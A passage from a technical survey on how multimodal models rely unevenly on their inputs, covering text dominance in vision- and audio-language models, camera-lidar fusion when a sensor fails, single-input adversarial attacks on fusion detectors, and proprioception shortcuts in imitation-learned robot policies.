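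*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports a comparable shortfall in LLaVA, a 2023 vision-language model built from the language model Vicuna. On general-knowledge and science tests without images, LLaVA did consistently worse than Vicuna and was overconfident, although both models received the same information. Dependence on images is only one possible cause, because training on images may instead have erased some of what Vicuna had learned.

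### Visual questions answered without the image

Vision-language models can answer many questions about pictures without receiving the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions can be answered from clues in their wording or options, and others from facts that a language model learned in training.

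Models can also answer many video benchmark questions without the video. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57.1% on the MMVU benchmark with no video, and language models with no visual training answered about 39–45% of video questions correctly on average. Some vision-language models at first refused to answer without the video but answered readily after a slight change to the prompt, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model needs the video.

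A high score without the image shows that a model can answer many of the questions from the text alone, but not that it ignores the image when it has one. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models including several GPT and Gemini versions scored 49–60% on 960 questions without the image and 57–94% with it. The model that scored 94% therefore gained at least 34 points from the image.

Benchmark designers can also write questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. On the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models released between 2024 and 2026 scored 1–9% without the image. Such questions are good for testing vision but cannot reveal brittleness, because even a perfectly robust model would fail them without the image. A brittleness test needs questions that can be answered from the text alone, which designers of vision benchmarks try to exclude.

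### Text dominance when channels conflict

In many conflict tests, models have followed text over images or sound, a pattern known as *text dominance*. Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the models' average accuracy for different combinations of correct and replaced channels, on the version of the benchmark with AI-generated video and sound.

| Channels that show the right subject | Accuracy |
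|---|---|
| Text, video and audio | 90.0% |
| Text and video | 89.3% |
| Text and audio | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Audio only | 36.4% |

Replacing the text lowers accuracy by about 22% relative to accuracy with all channels intact, while replacing the video lowers it by 7% and replacing the audio by at most 1%. The models relied on text so heavily that they were more accurate when only the text was right (79.6%) than when only the text was wrong (70.5%). When the text was wrong and the video was right, correct audio added less than 2 points.

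The materials may explain part of this. The text is a short narrative passage, and Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be richer than the recordings, even though people can identify the subject equally well from either. The answer options also matter. When the researchers removed these options for two versions of Qwen3-Omni, a 2025 model, replacing the text still lowered accuracy more than replacing the video or audio. But when they replaced two channels, accuracy fell to about 6%, and correct text helped less than correct video or audio. That low score may not be a fault, because the three channels then usually show three different subjects and nothing marks one as the original.

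The models were also poor at detecting conflict. Each question included an option to decline to answer. When all three channels had been replaced, human annotators declined about 98% of the time, while the models declined between 14% and 81% of the time. When two channels were wrong, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and it cut Gemini 2.0's accuracy with all three channels replaced from 82% to 53%.

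Al Nazi and colleagues also report that audio made a negative average contribution in seven of the ten models, and conclude that it harms them. The scoring exaggerates this harm. A model usually scores by declining to answer when every channel has been replaced, but by naming the right fact when only the audio is correct. A model that declines readily therefore scores better with no correct channel than with correct audio, which makes the audio look harmful. Gemini 2.0 had the most negative value for audio and also declined most often.

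*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) provides better evidence about audio. It tested four models that answered 77–97% of questions correctly from a recording alone, so they could understand the speech. When text contradicted the recording, all four still followed the text at least some of the time, and they did so much more often than when the recording's content was also given as text. The information was the same in both versions, so the preference must depend on the form of the input. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also found strong text dominance in audio-language models, in a test that put the text first in half of the prompts and the audio first in the rest.

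### Cases in which the image wins

Text dominance is not universal. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models an image, a sound and a sentence that each pointed to a different answer, such as a different animal. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025 or 2026. The questions did not mention seeing or hearing and offered no answer options.

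Earlier tests usually compared a photograph with a written claim, so the channel and the kind of evidence it carried changed together. Piao and colleagues varied them independently. The image was either a photograph or a picture of a sentence such as "A cat is involved here", and the sound was either a real recording or a synthetic voice reading such a sentence. They built 2,000 sets of conflicting labels and presented each in all four combinations of image and sound, for 8,000 samples.

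The models followed the image more often than any other input in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and condition. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni with an image of a written sentence. When the audio was a spoken sentence, this model followed a photograph in 49.7% of its responses but a written sentence in only 12.7%. Audio, by contrast, had more influence when it was speech. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed a real recording in 0.9% of its responses and a spoken sentence in 25.4%. Piao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, since vision encoders mostly train on the content of pictures and audio encoders often train to transcribe speech.

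No channel in this benchmark is more trustworthy than another, so the best response is to point out the conflict. When each of the three channels carried a different sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out the conflict or reported all three sentences 60.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni.

The order of the inputs also made a large difference. With sentences in all three channels, Gemma 4 followed the image in 76% of its responses when the image came first, 17% when it was in the middle and 46% when it was last. Averaged over all six orders, it still followed the image more often than the text (46.5% to 24.7%). A conflict test that uses only one order can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of a preference's strength.

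In Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark, replacing the text hurt the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni more than replacing any other channel did. In Tri-PvP, the same model's answers tended to follow the image. Because one model gave both results, a decline in text dominance among newer models can't fully explain the difference. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain it, including the length of the text, the answer options and whether two channels agree against the third.

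"Text" can also mean words inside an image. In a test in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), seven models had to name the animal in a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, and Grok 4 Fast did so in 38. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs and asks models where the photographs were taken. On questions about the country, the text-dominance rate was 56.8% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Removing the image channel would also remove the misleading words, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would perform without images.

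In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as a picture of the same text. The models accepted the passage more readily as a picture. When a text passage and a pictured passage contradicted each other, which one prevailed depended on the input order, the model and the dataset. A single figure for a model's text dominance is therefore hard to generalize from one test to another.

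### Where the preference forms

Piao and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity, before it writes anything, predicts which channel it will follow. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activity at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer. Most probes beat chance within the first two layers. For photographs, the image probe on Qwen2.5-Omni reached about 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In Gemma 4, the probes became more accurate up to the middle and late layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those layers but does not prove that they cause the choice.

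In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, training the adapter that passes audio to the language model did not reduce text dominance, but changing the language model itself did. This result and the models' good scores on audio alone both suggest that text dominance comes from how the language model weighs the evidence.

Wang and colleagues examined the internal state of the sentiment model that follows misleading words. On most conflicting clips, the combined state was as close to the text-only state as when the channels agreed, so it was a poor indicator of conflict. The model's separate predictions from video and text were a better indicator. On one dataset, they contradicted each other on 73% of the conflicting clips but only 27% of the others. The separate predictions therefore contained evidence of many conflicts, but the model lost most of it when it combined the channels.

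### Sentiment and unequal information

Relying heavily on text may be sensible in sentiment analysis, because words often reveal more about a speaker's opinion than the face or voice does. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified video clips as negative, neutral or positive. Their system, which builds on the 2018 text encoder BERT, had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three classes) of 0.655 with all channels, 0.454 without text and 0.148 with no input.

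Audio and video therefore carry information, but they add little to the text. A text-only model scored 0.658, slightly more than the full system. The system also had some preparation for missing text, because its main network sometimes trained with whole channels hidden. The drop from 0.655 to 0.454 could come mostly from losing the information in the text. To show that the system had neglected audio and video, researchers would need a model trained on those two channels alone that clearly beats 0.454.

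Kong and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing robustness to corrupted text. They first hid words after the text encoder had read the whole sentence, and the system scored 0.639 on their validation clips. It scored 0.607 when they deleted the same words before encoding. In the first test, the encoder's output for neighbouring words still contained information about the hidden words, which made the system look more robust than it was.

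Some benchmarks build in the assumption that text matters most. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, label language the dominant modality and audio and video the inferior ones. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, show that the ranking depends on the task. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on a single channel, using the best text and video encoders that Kenneth and colleagues tried.

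| Dataset and task | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHuSE: identify the style of humour | 74.9% | 60.5% | 43.7% |
| UR-FUNNY: detect humour | 62.5% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| MUStARD: detect sarcasm | 70.3% | 78.1% | 77.1% |

Relying mainly on text would be reasonable on MultiHuSE but not on MUStARD. The ranking of channels also depends on the encoders, since a strong text encoder paired with a weaker video encoder can make text look more informative than it would if both were equally good.

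On MultiHuSE, Kenneth and colleagues let all three channels exchange information and then tested each channel's part of the network. The text part scored only 56.4%, down from 74.9% for text alone, a drop they call strong-modality collapse. But the full model still scored 72.4%, so most of the information had survived. The video part scored 67.4%, although video alone reached only about 41% with the same encoder, probably because features from the text had moved into the video part. Despite its high score, the video part would therefore probably fail along with the text, making it a poor backup. The text part's low score is ambiguous because the researchers tested it with a classifier trained before fusion, which may no longer suit the altered features.

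Multimodal models can rely mainly on the face to identify emotions when they have no words to rely on. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, on 7,442 clips of actors. With face and voice together, the models made much the same kinds of mistake as with the face alone. When Gemma 3n misjudged a voice by itself, it mostly answered "neutral", but this error almost disappeared when it was also shown the face. The paper compares error patterns, not accuracy, so relying more on the face may have been justified.

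Unequal information can explain why a model usually relies on the words, but on Wang and colleagues' conflicting clips it relied on them too much. Depending on the dataset, between 41% and 83% of the model's answers on those clips followed the sentiment of the text, even though its video-only answers were right 55–84% of the time. Always following the face when it contradicts the words would not solve the problem. If one clip in ten had misleading words, the rates of 73% and 27% imply that only about 23% of contradictions would come from such clips. In most of the rest, the words would be accurate and the model would probably have misread the face. Graded measures of disagreement separate the two kinds of clip better than this yes-or-no rule, but a model that favours text can still be right on average while failing on sarcasm.

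## Camera and lidar fusion when one sensor fails

A lidar return gives a position in space, whereas a camera pixel gives only a direction, so a detector needs a common format before it can combine them. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used a bird's-eye-view map for this, and the design has become common. Errors from a faulty sensor can enter the shared map and affect everything the detector computes afterwards.

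### How two sensors become one map

BEVFusion's image network turns the picture from each of six cameras into a grid of 32 × 88 features. For each feature, it estimates the probability that the object shown there is at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at each of the 118 points along the line of sight, scaled by the probability for that distance. The six cameras together produce about two million points. BEVFusion divides the ground into a grid of cells, for example 0.4 metres wide, and pools the features in each cell regardless of height. A second network extracts features from the lidar scan, and BEVFusion flattens these onto the same ground grid.

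Each cell now holds two lists of numbers, one per sensor. BEVFusion joins them end to end and passes the map through convolutional layers, which also mix in neighbouring cells. Leaving out the neighbours, the first step in such a layer is

output = W_cam × camera features + W_lid × lidar features + b

The weights W_cam and W_lid and the constant b are fixed after training, and no term in the sum depends on whether a sensor is healthy. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair Before You Fuse* that a degraded sensor's features still have the expected shape, so they enter the fusion step like any others. They then alter the same outputs that carry the healthy sensor's information.

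Calibration errors also enter at this stage. BEVFusion calculates in advance which cell each camera point belongs to, using the cameras' calibrated positions. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the features of a car 50 metres away land about 0.9 metres to one side, or two cells from where the lidar places the same car.

### Total and partial loss

Losing the lidar usually reduces detection accuracy much more than losing the cameras. Thai and colleagues compiled published results for several detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and reran one of the detectors, MoME. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) as a percentage.

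| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar removed | All cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |

All six detectors lose at least three times as many points without lidar as without cameras. Their scores are within four points of each other without cameras but range from 0 to 42 without lidar. Differences in design explain some of that range. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) notes that TransFusion relies on lidar features to propose where objects might be and uses images only as a supplement. Without lidar, it has no proposals to refine with images.

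Partial failures show the same asymmetry. Sadeghian and colleagues report results for a different detector also called BEVFusion, which another group published in 2022. It scored 67.9 with both sensors working. Removing every camera except the front one lowered the score to 65.1, whereas limiting the lidar to the 120 degrees in front lowered it to 41.5. With no lidar, the detector scored 12.4.

Performance also depends on how the lidar fails. In Thai and colleagues' comparison, CMT scored 54.9 and MoME 54.8 when the lidar's 32 beams were cut to four, but 43.9 and 48.2 when it kept all its beams and only a 120-degree view. The narrow view leaves two thirds of the surroundings to the cameras, whereas a four-beam scan still gives some distances in every direction.

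### How much of the asymmetry is information

Even a perfectly robust detector would show some of this asymmetry. Liu and colleagues trained versions of BEVFusion on each sensor alone, which makes it possible to split the losses that Essl and colleagues measured into missing information and brittleness:

| Sensor lost | Both sensors | Model trained on the other sensor alone | BEVFusion after the loss | Missing information | Shortfall |
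|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 66.9 | 33.3 | 1.1 | 33.6 | 32.2 |
| Cameras | 66.9 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

Losing the lidar lowers the score by 55.3 points more than losing the cameras does. Missing information accounts for 24.3 of those points and the shortfall for the other 31.0, so a little over half of the difference comes from how the fused network uses its inputs. The split is approximate because the single-sensor models were trained on a shorter schedule. Training with both sensors on that schedule gave a score of 66.4, so the shorter schedule probably has only a small effect.

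A better camera-only model would change the split. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, used StreamPETR, which scores 55.0. Measured against that score, missing information explains only 11.9 points of BEVFusion's loss without lidar. But StreamPETR has a different design and also uses earlier video frames, so although it better indicates what cameras can support, Liu and colleagues' model is a better guide to how fusion affected BEVFusion's use of its images.

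Cao and colleagues ran StreamPETR and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. Of the objects that at least one detector found, the lidar detector found 88% and the camera detector 67%. This advantage for lidar is far smaller than the gap between BEVFusion's mAP scores of 56.4 and 1.1, although the percentages ignore false alarms and so are not directly comparable with mAP.

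Lidar's advantage over cameras also depends on distance and the kind of object. Within 10 metres of the car, the lidar detector found 84% of objects and the camera detector 81%. Between 30 and 50 metres, the figures were 57% and 38%. For traffic cones, the camera detector did slightly better overall, with 47% against 45%. Small objects return few laser points, so a detector that relies mainly on lidar may do worst on the objects for which its cameras would help most.

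Cameras are the better sensor for some tasks, so the asymmetry in object detection does not hold generally. Liu and colleagues also trained BEVFusion to mark lanes, crossings and other ground areas on the map. Measured by the overlap between predicted and true areas, the camera-only version scored 56.6% and the lidar-only version 48.6%. The asymmetry persists in object detectors that train with missing sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026), which uses modality dropout, keeps 85% of its mAP without cameras but only 67% without lidar.

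### Weather and misalignment

Bad weather can degrade both sensors at once. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, list mAP scores under simulated weather for detectors of each kind:

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
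| CMT | Both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 |

Snow nearly disables the camera-only detector, but BEVFusion still beats the lidar-only detector by 6.9 points, compared with 9.2 in clear weather. In fog, the lidar-only detector loses 15.5 points and BEVFusion loses 14.4, so fusion still helps in all three conditions. Results are similar in real rain, where Liu and colleagues report 69.9 for BEVFusion and 59.2 for CenterPoint on nuScenes drives.

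Misalignment is a harder test. Essl and colleagues measured its effect with the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

| Condition | BEVFusion | Averaging variant |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, aligned | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| Mild spatial misalignment | 0.584 | 0.592 |
| Moderate | 0.494 | 0.511 |
| Severe | 0.424 | 0.441 |
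| Lidar alone | 0.536 | 0.696 |

The averaging variant scores almost as well without its cameras, but even mild misalignment lowers its score by more than 0.1. If the misalignment leaves the lidar's own positions correct, switching off the cameras would restore nearly the full score. This would also help BEVFusion under moderate or severe misalignment, even though it was not trained to handle missing cameras.

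These tests use recorded drives, and most add the fault afterwards in software. They measure how a detector responds to a fault, not how often such faults cause accidents in deployed vehicles.

### When the healthy sensor would do better alone

Adding a second sensor can leave a system worse off than having only one if that second sensor fails. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing fused systems with lidar-only versions of the same systems. The task was to assign every lidar point to a category and an individual object. The score, panoptic quality, is a percentage that rewards both finding objects and outlining them correctly. All the fused systems were trained with camera images randomly dropped.

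| System | Lidar-only version | Fused, both sensors | Fused, cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Every fused system beats its lidar-only version when it has camera input but falls below it when the cameras are lost, even though both versions then have the same information. The first three fall short by 4.2 to 5.0 points. These systems are therefore brittle to losing their cameras, even though lidar is the stronger sensor here.

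Mohan and colleagues also tested a natural fault. They trained the systems on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes, where the images were dark but the lidar worked normally. The first three fused systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, and UP-Fuse scored 0.1 above. The test is small and is missing four kinds of object, but it involves no artificial corruption and the cameras stay on.

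This seems to conflict with the weather results, in which fusion kept its advantage. Darkness affects only the cameras, whereas fog also weakens the lidar-only detector used as the baseline. The night test also excluded all dark images from training. The tasks and systems differ too, so the results don't show which difference matters most.

UP-Fuse limits the harm by estimating how unreliable each part of the camera features is. Its training includes pairs of original and corrupted images, and a small network learns to predict how far the corruption has moved the features. The system turns that prediction into an uncertainty U between 0 and 1:

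fused features = lidar features + weighted sum of (1 − U) × camera features

When U is 1, the camera term disappears and the lidar features pass through unchanged. Training on corrupted images without this estimate slightly lowered the score with both sensors working, from 79.6 to 78.9. Adding the estimate raised it to 80.7. Mohan and colleagues conclude that robustness needs both a suitable architecture and suitable training data.

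UP-Fuse can work without cameras because it relies on lidar, but it cannot work without lidar. It uses lidar distances to decide where the camera features belong, so it cannot place those features if the lidar fails.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes harm from a corrupted sensor as a recurring failure, with drops of 5 to 16 points for leading systems. Its summary draws on the same experiments, so it adds no independent evidence.

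### Attacks on one of several inputs

Before most of these detectors existed, Kim and Ghosh studied whether one corrupted input could make a fusion model fail even when its other inputs were good (*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, 2019). As a remedy, they trained models alternately on clean data and on data with one corrupted source. They also formulated the problem for deliberate attacks but did not test any.

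*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports what it describes as the first such experiments. One system detected cars from three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar, and a depth map calculated from stereo cameras. The attacker knew the whole network and could change each value in one input by up to 16 levels out of 256. The table gives average precision for cars, which was 93.5% without an attack.

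| Input attacked | Standard fused model | Model trained without that input | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 14.3 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Lidar depth | 1.6 | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |

Any two of the three inputs are enough for at least 90%, yet an attack on any one of them defeats the standard model. A model that depended on lidar alone would have withstood attacks on the other two. Spreading a model's sensitivity over several channels therefore does not by itself make it robust.

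This can happen when a system averages its channels. Suppose that three channels each give a score of +1 for "car", and the system answers "car" if their average is positive. Removing any one channel leaves the average at +1, so a removal test shows no reliance on any of them. But if an attacker changes one score to −5, the average becomes −1 and the answer is wrong. A single channel can therefore outweigh the other two even though the system works without it. If the system used the median instead, the result would still be +1.

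Yang and colleagues tested a system of this kind, which averaged the outputs of three single-input networks, and found it about as vulnerable as the standard model. The same weakness appeared in a system that recognised kitchen activities from images, motion and sound. It identified 30.2% of actions correctly without an attack and none when the researchers attacked any one input.

Their defence adds a network that compares the three sets of features, estimates which input disagrees with the others, and gives most weight to a fusion step that excludes it. The network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time on the driving data, but did less well on the kitchen videos, whose inputs share less information. Redundancy can therefore help a system detect a fault as well as survive one, provided that the network learns to compare the inputs.

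These attacks are a worst case, because few real faults are tailored to a network's weaknesses. The three inputs are also not fully independent, since the colour image and the stereo depth both come from cameras. A dirty lens could spoil both, leaving the lidar in disagreement with the other two inputs.

### Deciding which sensor to trust

When a camera and a lidar disagree, a system with only those two sensors can't use a majority vote to tell which one is at fault, so later systems look for other signs. Zhao and colleagues' SARFusion has separate camera, lidar and fusion branches, and a router that chooses one branch for each possible object based on local features and an estimate of the overall conditions. In simulated fog, it scored 69.2, compared with 61.4 for CMT. The branches needed the router to work well. Without it, the system scored 52.4 on clean data, compared with 70.7 for a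 single fusion branch.

Sadeghian and colleagues weight each sensor's contribution by a confidence score. Without lidar, their full system reached 24.6 mAP, while a version without its three main components reached 5.1. Combining earlier frames and camera views raised mAP from 5.1 to 17.2, a new fusion step raised it to 20.4, and the confidence scores added the last 4.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from making better use of the cameras rather than from detecting that the lidar had failed.

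A system that handles a missing sensor well can still fail when a sensor is present but gives bad data. MoME sends possible objects to camera, lidar or combined branches that were trained on sensor failures. In Thai and colleagues' comparison, it scored 42.4 without lidar, the highest of any detector. Under moderate lidar crosstalk, a simulation of interference between lidars, it scored only 10.8, so switching the lidar off would have roughly quadrupled its score. BEVFusion averaged 67.3 over five strengths of crosstalk, so the fault isn't inherently severe. Thai and colleagues' method, which corrects each sensor's features before fusion, raised MoME's score only from 10.8 to 16.3.

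## Robot and driving policies trained from demonstrations

A car detector only has to describe the road, but a robot's actions also change what its sensors pick up next. Many robots and some self-driving cars learn to act by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns from recordings of an expert doing the task. The resulting network is a *policy*, a rule that turns each observation into an action. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, treats every moment of a recording as a separate training example and minimizes

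average of ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

where oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the expert's action, and π(oₜ) is the policy's. For a robot arm, the observation usually combines camera images with *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joint angles, gripper position and gripper opening. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), it also includes a written instruction.

### Why demonstrations make channels redundant

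An expert who picks up a pen looks at it and moves the gripper towards it, so what the expert sees determines the gripper's path. Suppose that every demonstration uses an 80 cm table. One policy could lower the gripper until the camera shows the pen between its fingers, and another could lower it until the height reading is 80 cm. Both would reproduce every demonstration. On a 72 cm table, the policy that uses the height reading would close the gripper 8 cm above the pen, and on a 90 cm table it would drive the gripper into the surface. The reading is accurate on all three tables, but it indicates the pen's height only on the 80 cm table.

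Instructions are redundant when the scene alone identifies the task. If every training scene with a bowl and a plate comes with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the policy can learn the task from the image alone. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) points out that LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, usually has only one task per table layout. It also cites an audit of vision-language-action (VLA) training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique.

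### Proprioception and vision

Adding proprioception can make a robot perform worse even when every sensor works. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies using vision and proprioception did 15.8% worse than policies using vision alone. Average success fell from 72.6% to 62.8% on their eight simulated tasks, and from 63% to 43% on six tasks with real robots. In each test, the objects started in random positions, while the gripper always started in the same place.

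Lu and colleagues tested when the extra input does harm by letting a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task but handing control to the combined policy for ten timesteps. The swap made little difference during a steady movement, such as moving forward, but it clearly lowered success when the arm was changing movements and had to locate the base or fit the parts together. They conclude that the combined policy uses vision too little at these transitions.

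The swap shows when the combined policy does harm, but not which input is responsible. Locating an object may be the hardest part of the task, and any weaker policy would then do most of its harm there. Placing objects outside their usual range of positions is a more direct test, because only vision can reveal where they are. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Task | Vision only, usual positions | Vision only, new positions | Both inputs, usual positions | Both inputs, new positions |
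|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 82.6% | 78% | 74.6% | 62% |
| Bin-picking | 63.2% | 59% | 48.8% | 32% |
| Stacking | 65.8% | 63% | 54.6% | 49% |
| Threading | 43.6% | 32% | 33.2% | 28% |

The combined policy lost more than the vision-only policy on three of the four tasks. Threading was the exception, perhaps because it needs precision that vision alone does not provide.

Lu and colleagues attribute the deficit to competition during training, like that between 2z and z in the two-weight model. As a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, whereas the reading of the gripper's opening changes directly, so the policy learns from it faster. The deficit also depends on how the network combines its inputs. When Lu and colleagues added the two sets of features instead of concatenating them as usual, success on assembly rose to 95%, compared with 82% for vision alone, but the combined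 policy still did worse than vision alone on the other seven tasks.

### Removing proprioception

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed proprioception from the policies' inputs. Average success across their real-world tasks rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. In familiar positions, the policies with and without proprioception performed about equally well.

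The policy also predicted each movement relative to the gripper's current position, and the full version had two wide-angle cameras on the wrist for a better view of the workspace. A series of tests on one task, putting a pen in a holder, helps separate the effects of the design choices. All the demonstrations used an 80 cm table. The results table gives successes out of 30, and every version used relative movements.

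| Version | 72 cm table | 80 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrist camera, with proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Same, with the height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, with random noise added to the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Ordinary wrist camera, no proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras, no proprioception | 30 | 30 | 29 |

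Shifting the height reading by the difference in table height restored perfect performance, so the reading had caused the failure and the images were good enough for the task. A policy that had wide-angle cameras but kept proprioception still never succeeded at new heights, so the cameras alone could not fix the problem. The way policies represented their actions was just as important. Even without proprioception, policies that predicted absolute positions or changes in joint angles scored zero at new heights and new horizontal positions.

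The overhead camera caused a similar problem. On a 100 cm table, the policy without proprioception failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a pen just below the gripper looks much the same at any table height, but the overhead view changes with the height of the table. An overhead image can therefore tie actions to absolute positions, as a height reading can.

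Zhao and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that proprioceptive input inherently limits generalization to new positions. When they trained the policy with proprioception on tables from 75 to 84 cm high, its success rate at new heights rose only to 12%, but both test heights were outside that range. Removing proprioception can also make the policy sensitive to the background, and a two-armed robot without it sometimes moves its idle arm unexpectedly.

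### When proprioception helps

Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, kept proprioception but changed how they encoded it. Their robot slides on rails behind a shop's shelves and sets fallen bottles upright. They compared giving the robot's absolute position on the rails, giving its position relative to where it started that attempt, and leaving the position out. The arm's joint readings stayed the same in all three versions.

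| Rail position | Familiar positions | New positions and bottles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Relative to the start | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Left out | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With absolute positions as input, the policy failed almost completely, and the robot moved so dangerously in new positions that the researchers stopped the test. Relative positions worked best, probably because they show how far the robot has moved without tying an action to one place on the rails. Most of their advantage over using no position input came from familiar conditions, and the test was small. The action encoding changed along with the position encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

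Other evidence suggests that proprioception is useful if the policy doesn't rely on it too much. Lu and colleagues cite HPT, an earlier robot model that did clearly better with proprioception. Their policy combining vision and proprioception beat vision alone on all eight simulated tasks once they slowed learning from proprioception at the transitions. On threading, which needs precise movements, it scored 53.0%, compared with 43.6% for vision alone.

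A robot's starting pose can also be a shortcut. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied a simulated humanoid whose task was to pick up an apple with the closer hand. From one starting pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Swapping the angles of selected arm joints between two starting poses changed which hand it favoured.

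An earlier version of Jung and Park's training data had only two starting poses, each linked to where the apple was, so the policy could infer the apple's position from the pose. They replaced these with eight poses and put the apple on the left and right equally often for each. This made the policy much more robust with about the same number of demonstrations. They note that a new pose changes the camera images as well as the joint readings, so the preference may not come from proprioception alone.

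### Instructions that the scene gives away

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs and variants under seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. On the original tasks, the models' success rates ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%. The table gives the average drop in success rate across the ten.

| What changed | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 points |
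| Image noise | 40 points |
| Object layout | 30 points |
| Lighting | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points |
| Background | 23 points |

Rewording the instruction did the least harm after changing the background, although the drop ranged from 14 to 50 points across models. A small drop could mean that a model understands language well or that it ignores the instruction, since a policy whose actions depend only on the other inputs would have no drop at all. Three hypothetical policies show which tests can distinguish understanding the instruction from ignoring it. Each has learned one task in a scene where other tasks are also possible.

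| Policy | Reworded instruction | Blank instruction | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction and uses the scene if there is none | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ignores the instruction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Does the old task |
| Recognizes only the exact training sentence | Fails | Fails | Fails |

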